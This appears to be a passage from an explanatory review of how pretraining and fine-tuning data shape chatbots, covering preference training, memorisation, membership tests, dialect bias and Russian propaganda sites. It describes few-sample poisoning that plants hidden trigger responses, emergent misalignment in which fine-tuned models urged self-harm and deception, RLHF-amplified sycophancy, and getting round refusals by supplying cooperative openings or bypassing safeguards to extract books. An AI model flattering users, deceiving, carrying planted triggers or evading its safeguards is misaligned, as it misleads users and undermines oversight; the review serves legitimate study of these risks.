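Changing one narrow behaviour can take far less text than changing a broad association. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a small number of planted documents can teach a model a hidden response to an unusual phrase, and that the number needed hardly rises with the size of the model or its corpus. So few are enough because almost nothing else in the corpus shows a different response to that phrase. A broad association, such as the one between nurses and women, comes from a huge number of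 ordinary sentences, so a few documents that contradict it barely change the proportions.

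## Experiments with fine-tuning data

Although fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, it largely determines how a chatbot sounds, what it refuses and how long its answers are. Fine-tuning data is also much easier to change than a pretraining corpus, so researchers have run many experiments on how faults in the data affect the finished chatbot.

### Where the examples come from

Companies pay people to write some of the example answers. Others come from forum posts, with the question used as the user's message and a popular reply as the chatbot's. Developers also use real conversations between chatbots and users, and conversations written entirely by a stronger model. For ratings, a person or another model picks the better of two answers.

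Ettinger and colleagues published the whole set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly instead of reasoning at length first. The last column gives the number of pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same request.

| Kind of example | Example answers | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and other reasoning with checkable answers | 470,454 | 0 |
| Code | 328,614 | 41,647 |
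| Real user chats (WildChat) | 302,406 | 30,248 |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 27,089 |
| Use of tools such as web search | 227,579 | 0 |
| Instructions with checkable requirements | 136,833 | 41,724 |
| Safety | 110,295 | 26,671 |
| Science | 103,825 | 35,008 |
| Many languages (Aya) | 99,987 | 6,523 |
| Volunteers' conversations (OpenAssistant) | 7,132 | 493 |
| Other | 95,050 | 50,519 |
| Total | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |

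WildChat is a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. The requests are real, but Ai2 replaced the replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Models wrote most of the other answers too. The main exceptions are the volunteer-written Aya and OpenAssistant, which make up 5% of the set. Because so much of the text came from other companies' models, Ai2 had to filter out answers that mentioned another developer.

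Real chats are not a balanced sample of what people want from a chatbot. In a draft set of 57,819 chat requests for reinforcement learning, four characters from one video game appeared 4,560 times. Ai2 then limited every character to ten requests.

Companies that run chatbots have far more conversations to draw on. OpenAI's policy allows it to train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business customers' chats by default. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on that whole conversation. Anthropic adopted a similar opt-out rule for personal Claude accounts in autumn 2025, and Google's Gemini app has a setting that controls whether chats can be used for training.

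### Imitating answers and preferring them

Imitation, or next-token training on example answers, makes a model write more like the examples, faults included. Preference training uses the pairs instead. In the classic method, a second network called a reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers fit the scores to the ratings with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

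P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have the same score, each should win half the comparisons. A gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 0.1 means 52.5%. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty of strength β holds the model near its starting point. In theory, the process ends here:

odds of A over B after training = odds before × e^((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

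Suppose the model was equally likely to choose A or B at first, the gap is 0.1 and β is 0.05. The odds become e² to 1, so the model chooses A over B 88% of the time, although raters preferred it only 52.5% of the time. Real training runs may stop well short of this point, but the formula shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a chatbot.

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For many pairs, instead of having answers rated, they took the better answer from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a version with 0.6 billion. Imitating the larger model's answers had begun to harm the reasoning version of Olmo 3, but the same kind of answers still helped when paired with worse ones.

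GPT-4.1 also judged answers from a range of models. At first nearly all the answers were good, and training on the new pairs worked no better than training on an older set (an average of 55.4 on nine tests, against 55.5). Ensuring that the rejected answer in each pair was poor raised the average to 57.4. The contrast between the two answers evidently matters as much as the quality of the better one.

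### One thousand examples or two million

The best-known argument for a small, carefully chosen dataset is *LIMA* (2023), which describes fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short stories. The researchers wrote most of the rest themselves. People judged the model's answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's for 43% of test requests. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange examples for quality improved the answers, but using 16 times as many examples did not.

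The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it what style to use when answering people. They also admitted their model was less robust than commercial ones, because an unlucky random sample or a hostile request could easily produce a weak answer.

Olmo 3's set is about 2,000 times as large as LIMA's, partly because it has to cover tasks that LIMA's did not, such as calling a search engine. Later developers also added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The table shows the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct after each of its three training stages. AIME is a mathematics competition, and in AlpacaEval a model judges answers to everyday requests.

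| Test | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

The rise from 12.7 to 67.8 on competition problems is too large for a change in style to explain, although part of it may come from the model using methods from its midtraining data more reliably. Recall of facts barely changed. LIMA's claim has therefore held up much better for knowledge than for reasoning.

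As Ettinger and colleagues added preference pairs, scores for chat and logic puzzles improved until around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then flattened or fell. Scores on the AIME math exam kept rising for longer.

### Teaching facts the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it worse at recalling old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each factual question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts by how well it answered. It never gave the right answer to 36% of the questions.

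They then fine-tuned copies of the model on one group of facts at a time and tested them on different questions. They recorded each copy's scores when it performed best, usually after five to ten passes through the examples, and again after 50 passes. The last column covers only facts that the original model reliably knew.

| Facts in the training examples | All questions, best moment | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
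|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Rarely right | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

A model fine-tuned for 50 passes on unfamiliar facts got nearly half of the well-known ones wrong. Gekhman and colleagues link this to the long-standing conjecture that a model trained to state things for which it has no basis learns to make things up. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that newly taught answers become more probable even where they are irrelevant.

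The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, so the harm appeared late in training. When training stopped at the best point, leaving out the unfamiliar examples made almost no difference. Olmo 3's reasoning model made only two passes through its example answers, so the harm to a typical chatbot is probably far smaller than the 50-pass figures suggest. The natural mix, over a third of which was unfamiliar, lost less than two points.

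### Longer answers and agreeable answers

Raters often prefer longer answers, but the strength of that preference depends on the rater. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined human preference data in which preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Model judges can have a much stronger preference. When models ranked answers to medical questions in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an answer twice as long placed 1.3 ranks higher on average. In six-turn conversations, the difference was three ranks. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so the preference may not be entirely bias.

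In Olmo 3's unfiltered data, a fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged had a preferred answer at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues limited this difference to 100 tokens in the chat pairs. The resulting model wrote shorter answers and scored lower in mathematics, but performed better after reinforcement learning.

Correcting for length can create new problems. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while newer ones can overcorrect and penalise them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing one bias pushes training towards others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers other biases involving bold text, extra paragraphs and exclamation marks.

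Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an early study by Sharma and colleagues found that answers in Anthropic's public preference data were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows that finding, using three collections and accounting for whether the user was right. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

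A small bias can still matter if training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how this happens. Roughly, a model becomes more agreeable if, among the answers it already tends to give, those that agree with the user get higher rewards on average. The paper also notes that most earlier evidence is observational and doesn't clearly separate the possible causes.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. This is the company's own diagnosis, and the update included several changes.

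### Why chatbots write "delve" and "nuanced"

Chatbots overuse certain words, most notoriously "delve". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause by comparing the base and chatbot versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Both versions continued 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the chatbot 51.4 times. For "underscore", the figures were 4.3 and 124.9. The chatbot used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors did.

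Juzek and Ward then imitated the rating process. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. The participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair were similar in length and content, but one had many more of the suspect words. Participants preferred that version in 52.4% of the 4,039 usable ratings. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a score gap of only 0.1, but strong preference training could turn it into a marked tendency to use those words.

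The experiment makes raters a plausible source of such words, but it can't explain "delve" itself because Juzek and Ward left out abstracts containing the 21 best-known chatbot words, in case participants recognised them. The two Llama versions also differ in ways other than preference training, including their imitation examples. Since chatbots now write most such examples, a verbal habit could pass from one model to the next even if no rater liked it.

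Evidence about sentence patterns is weaker. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the overuse of "not X but Y" mainly to human ratings and partly to advertising copy on the web. It acknowledges that this is an inference, because it did not compare base models with tuned ones.

### When narrow bad examples spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of eight questions that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity.

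Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave harmfully outside coding, but this didn't happen when the training requests said that the code was for teaching. The writer's intentions implied by the examples therefore seem to matter more than the flawed code itself. One popular explanation is that pretraining text contains many harmful characters, and the simplest way for a model to fit the bad examples is to write like one of them.

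Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, reproduced the effect in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They fine-tuned it on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 other questions, ten times each. About 45% of the answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples, roughly 300, caused as much misalignment as the full set, but 1% caused little.

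Some examples did more harm than others. Paulo and colleagues ranked them using influence functions, then retrained the model on different selections. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A classifier's ratings of how harmful the answers looked were a poorer guide to their effect, so deleting only the worst-looking examples may leave the most damaging ones in place.

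Fine-tuning on bad examples hardly changes how some models behave. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 collections of such examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did 6.7 points worse on ordinary tests. Qwen's score may be low because the tuning method changed only part of its unusual network.

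Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original trigger, produced an average rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions across these models. However, the models had become more discriminatory, which those questions did not detect. Deception also increased in every model, though only slightly in Qwen 3.8.

The effect can also look easier to reverse than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a Qwen model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice. Training it on just 40 examples of safe advice then appeared to correct it, and further risky examples had little effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid correction largely disappeared and the model could be misaligned again.

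### Traits that pass through numbers

Filtering out bad content may not be enough when another model wrote the examples. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the rest. In one version of the experiment, the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

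The proposed explanation depends on the two models having the same starting parameters. The preference for owls slightly changes which numbers the first model tends to generate. Training the second model on those numbers moves its parameters in the same direction as the first model's, which also shifts its other preferences toward those of the first model. The transfer mostly failed between different base models.

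Researchers dispute whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of all the parameters. In their tests, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% without it. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

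*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model (160 million parameters). Transfer also occurred between models with different starting parameters, but it was much weaker. When the two models were identical, 97% of the students beat every comparison model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the pretraining text differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. In the small model, artificial lists that copied only how often each number occurred preserved 40% to 92% of the effect.

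The trait can also survive several generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested three chains of ten models, with each model trained on number lists from the one before. The original models mentioned owls in every test answer, the first generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although a trace of the preference was still detectable in its internal numbers. Two of the three chains began with models chosen because most of their lists passed the filter, so the preference might fade faster in other chains.

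These results suggest that Olmo 3 is unlikely to have picked up much this way from GPT-4.1 or Qwen, which have different base models. The risk is greater when a company uses one version of a model to generate examples for tuning another version built on the same base.

### How far fine-tuning overrides pretraining

Fine-tuning quickly changes how a model responds. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an Olmo 2 model on a basic mix of 100,000 examples, then tested the effect of adding one other kind of data at a time. Adding WildChat conversations raised the AlpacaEval chat score from 5.8 to 19.2. Adding instructions with checkable requirements raised the score on a test of following such instructions from 61.7 to 74.1. The MMLU score stayed between 49.9 and 53.4 whatever they added.

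Refusals are also easy to teach and easy to undo. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with an apology will probably go on to refuse, but if an attacker supplies a cooperative opening instead, the model may continue from there.

It is hard to add missing knowledge through fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct correctly answered 3.3% of a set of difficult factual questions from memory and 79.2% with web search. For questions like these, teaching a model to search the web is far more effective than teaching it the answers.

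Fine-tuning can shrink differences that come from pretraining, as it did with the advantage from Norwegian books, without removing them. Olmo 3's political leanings kept the same direction throughout fine-tuning, and tens of thousands of good examples did not fully repair a model trained on junk tweets. The earlier model also affects emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's internal numbers before narrow fine-tuning partly predict how badly it will answer each question afterward.

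Suppressed behaviour can also return. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Ji and others that tuned models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their pretraining text, and more strongly in larger models with more pretraining data. This may be one reason Llama complied with more harmful requests after extra training on ordinary web pages.

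## What the answers of deployed chatbots reveal

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Gemini without a particular source, so they have to use the chatbots' answers to infer what the models learned. A chatbot that recites several pages of a novel was almost certainly trained on that text, but a prejudiced or false answer is much weaker evidence because it can have several causes.

### Which books models remember

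In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) used the missing-name test that Jia and Nagaraj later applied to many more books. They asked two OpenAI models to fill in the hidden name in 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. GPT-4 was right for 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first Harry Potter book and 57% from *1984*. Always guessing "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time.

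| Kind of book | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Pulitzer prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-4 did best on books with many copies online. The correlation between its scores and the number of Google results for exact phrases from a book was 0.74 for books from before 1928, which are out of copyright in the United States, and 0.37 for later books. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both the copies and the scores, since people quote popular books more often and include them in more collections.

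This uneven memory affected other tasks. The models were better at dating books they had memorised, and when they got a name wrong, they tended to give the name of a character from one of those books. Literary scholars who use a chatbot would probably get better results for Sherlock Holmes than for most novels by Black authors.

The test also worked on a model whose training data is known. BERT, an early Google model, scored close to zero on almost every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The researchers then found that novel in BookCorpus, the collection of self-published books that Google had used to train BERT.

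### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Later studies measured whole passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, repeating this throughout the book. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict because the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average to reach it.

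By this measure, most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, practically all of *1984* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Models of similar size from Alibaba and DeepSeek had memorised 6% and 4% of *The Alchemist*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages picked at random from Books3, so an average does not show how much it memorised of particular books.

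The next table uses a stricter cut-off, a probability of at least 1%. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | First Harry Potter book | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels, so a model's failure to recite a book is no evidence that the book was missing from its training data.

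Extracting text from a model is much better evidence about its training data than failing to extract it. Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on books published after the Llama models' training and extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tried Phi 4, a model whose developers didn't use whole copyrighted books. From one essay collection, it could reproduce only famous passages that the author had quoted, such as lines from the King James Bible.

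*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts yielded 10% of a book or less.

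These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized, because the researchers used different settings for each one and had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% mainly reflects its safeguards. Newer models have replaced all four.

### Why models memorise repeated text

Each time a model trains on a text, the probabilities of that text's tokens rise slightly. Training on the rest of the corpus changes the same parameters in other ways, so a single pass over an unusual sentence usually has little lasting effect, while the effects of repeated copies add up. A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small gains for each token make the whole passage much more likely. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.5, the chance of generating the passage exactly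 is about one in a quadrillion. That chance rises to 0.5% when each token's probability is 0.9, and to 61% when it is 0.99.

*Hubble* (2025) describes models trained on texts repeated a set number of times. In a model with 8 billion parameters, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to measurably lower the loss on it, but a difference in exact reproduction appeared only at 16 copies. The models memorised popular and unpopular old books to nearly the same degree, which suggests that a book's fame matters mainly because it leads to more copies in the training data, and much less because other pages discuss the book.

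Repetition can come from whole copies of a book or from quotations on the web. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tried to tell these apart with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which they fine-tuned to reproduce more of what they had memorised. Across 81 copyrighted books, the amount recovered correlated at 0.70 with the number of reader ratings on Goodreads. The three models also memorised largely the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90, so their training data probably overlaps a great deal.

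The researchers then searched for the longest recovered passages in two large web corpora, one of them Olmo 3's. When the search ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of passages longer than 150 words had no match. About 90% had no exact match, but the looser search is the fairer comparison because a model can learn the same words from a web page with different punctuation. Most of the passages could therefore have come from the web. All but one of the 81 books are in Books3 or LibGen, but these collections are so large that this alone doesn't prove much. Court records are better evidence that companies obtained whole pirated books.

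### Tests for text that a model doesn't recite

A membership test is meant to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. Most are based on the assumption that a model gives higher probabilities to text it was trained on. The simplest test classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a chosen level. Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them, so another test also measures how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

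To check a test that detects whether a model was trained on a given text, researchers need some texts that were in the training corpus and others that weren't. WikiMIA, a well-known benchmark, used Wikipedia text from before 2017 for the first group and from after 2023 for the second. A test can therefore score well by detecting newer names and events, even if it can't tell whether the model was trained on the text.

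After Shi and colleagues removed such clues, even the best tests picked out the training text only 68% of the time. As a check, they trained a program to sort the texts by their words alone, without access to the model, and it did no better than chance. When they stopped matching the two groups for quality, date and vocabulary, the tests' scores changed by up to 42 percentage points, in no consistent direction. On web pages about mathematics, for example, the simple loss test's score rose 29 points and the compression test's fell 31.

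Earlier results fit this pattern. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) lists scores of about 50% to 70% from three earlier studies. The study that controlled the comparison most carefully had the lowest score.

The tests work much better on some kinds of text than on others. In Shi and colleagues' study, the more effective tests were right 88% of the time for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, 62% for ordinary web pages, and 50%, no better than guessing, for academic papers. The tests might therefore help show that a developer trained a chatbot on practice questions for a benchmark, but they are little use to a journalist who wants to know whether a chatbot was trained on a particular article.

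Even a fairly good test gives mostly false alarms if few of the texts were in the corpus. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles were in the corpus, and a test flags 20% of those and 5% of the others. It flags 20 articles correctly and 495 wrongly, so a flagged article has only about a 4% chance of having been in the corpus.

Many tests of whether a text was in a model's training data need the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which commercial developers often hide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only the model's written output. It measures how many short sequences of words the output shares with the text.

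### Harsher judgements of African American English

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English or standard American English and asked them about the writer. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises a further finding that the models described African Americans in comparatively positive terms when the prompt mentioned race openly, but judged them negatively when only the dialect hinted at race. The contrast was greatest in models trained on human ratings, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

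Newer studies also find dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) asked models to link personality traits to tweets that meant the same thing in each dialect. The bias was stronger when a model judged the two versions together than separately, so tests that show one text at a time may underestimate it. Naming the dialect made the bias even stronger. This differs from the earlier finding about open mentions of race, perhaps because developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialects. Fine-tuning against the bias reduced it for some traits, but the improvement often didn't persist in side-by-side comparisons.

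The pretraining corpus is an obvious possible source of the negative associations with African American English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, and filters remove a disproportionate share of it. But scarcity alone doesn't explain why the associations are negative. They could come from how people write about speakers of the dialect, or from the kinds of pages that quote them.

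Fine-tuning is another possible source of the bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, the networks that score answers during preference training. These agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in the dialect than on those in mainstream English. They often gave the dialect lower scores, and gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in the dialect. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn the bias from them. However, developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so the bias in the scores may itself come from pretraining.

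With an open model such as Olmo 3, researchers could compare the versions from each stage of training, as Gadhia and colleagues did for bias about jobs and gender. The comparison would show only when the bias appeared. To identify the text responsible, they would have to change the corpus and retrain the model, which outsiders can't do with a commercial chatbot.

### Chatbots and the Pravda network

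The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots often repeated false claims from a Russian fake news network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive. NewsGuard warned of "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with false stories to get them into training data or search results.

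*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported very different results. In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four did both. The researchers say NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions and relied on obscure ones designed to get past safety filters.

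They attribute most of the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 citations came in reply to the ten narrower questions, and none in reply to the other three, which were about well-known claims that the press had widely debunked. A chatbot that searches for a very specific story may find only the site that made it up, much as Google's summaries drew on a satirical article about eating rocks.

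This explanation is convincing for the citations, which come from retrieval, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. As Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge, someone can create a data void deliberately by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has had reason to cover. The sample is also small, since the 416 answers come from only 13 questions.

Retrieval of Pravda pages explains the false answers less well. Nearly all the citations of these pages came from Copilot, but Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Gemini may have learned these claims in training, found them on other sites, or accepted what the question implied. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

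Pravda articles could also enter training data directly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages cited the network, and most developers train on Wikipedia. Publishing so many articles probably helps the network less than it seems to, because deduplication removes repeated articles, though versions in different languages would survive. A few planted documents can teach a model a response to an unusual phrase, but planted claims about a well-covered war would be diluted by the large amount of other text about it.

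A newer audit, by the think tank Demos, covers a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the European Union has sanctioned. Demos analysed about 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, another 31% used them without naming the source, and 52% rebutted them. One model, from the French company Mistral, confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations and cited the foundation as its source. Demos, too, focuses on retrieval, warning about false material on respectable-looking sites that chatbots find when they search. Its figures can't be used to tell whether the problem has grown since 2025, because the claims and the models were different.

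### Separating training from everything else

Auditors can rule out retrieval by turning web search off. If a false claim disappears, it came from the web. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, but the wording of the question may also have suggested it. The studies of open-weight models and books avoid both problems because the researchers ran the models themselves without a search tool, and the passages were far too long to guess.

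Fine-tuning can hide what a model learned in pretraining. Liu and colleagues tested several versions of Llama 3.1 405B on the same books, counting matches as short as five words. They recovered up to 92% of a book from the base model but only 10% to 25% from the version fine-tuned as a chatbot. Further fine-tuning on another author's novels raised the figure to between 50% and 80%. Audits of finished chatbots can therefore miss much of what is stored in the parameters.

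Filters outside the model also affect what users see. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it had been about to quote. Answers can also depend on the system prompt, the instructions that the company places before each conversation. In the experiments on subliminal learning, one model showed its acquired preference for wolves mainly when it had the system prompt used in training. Auditors can avoid some companies' system prompts by using the API, but the answers may then differ from what ordinary users see.
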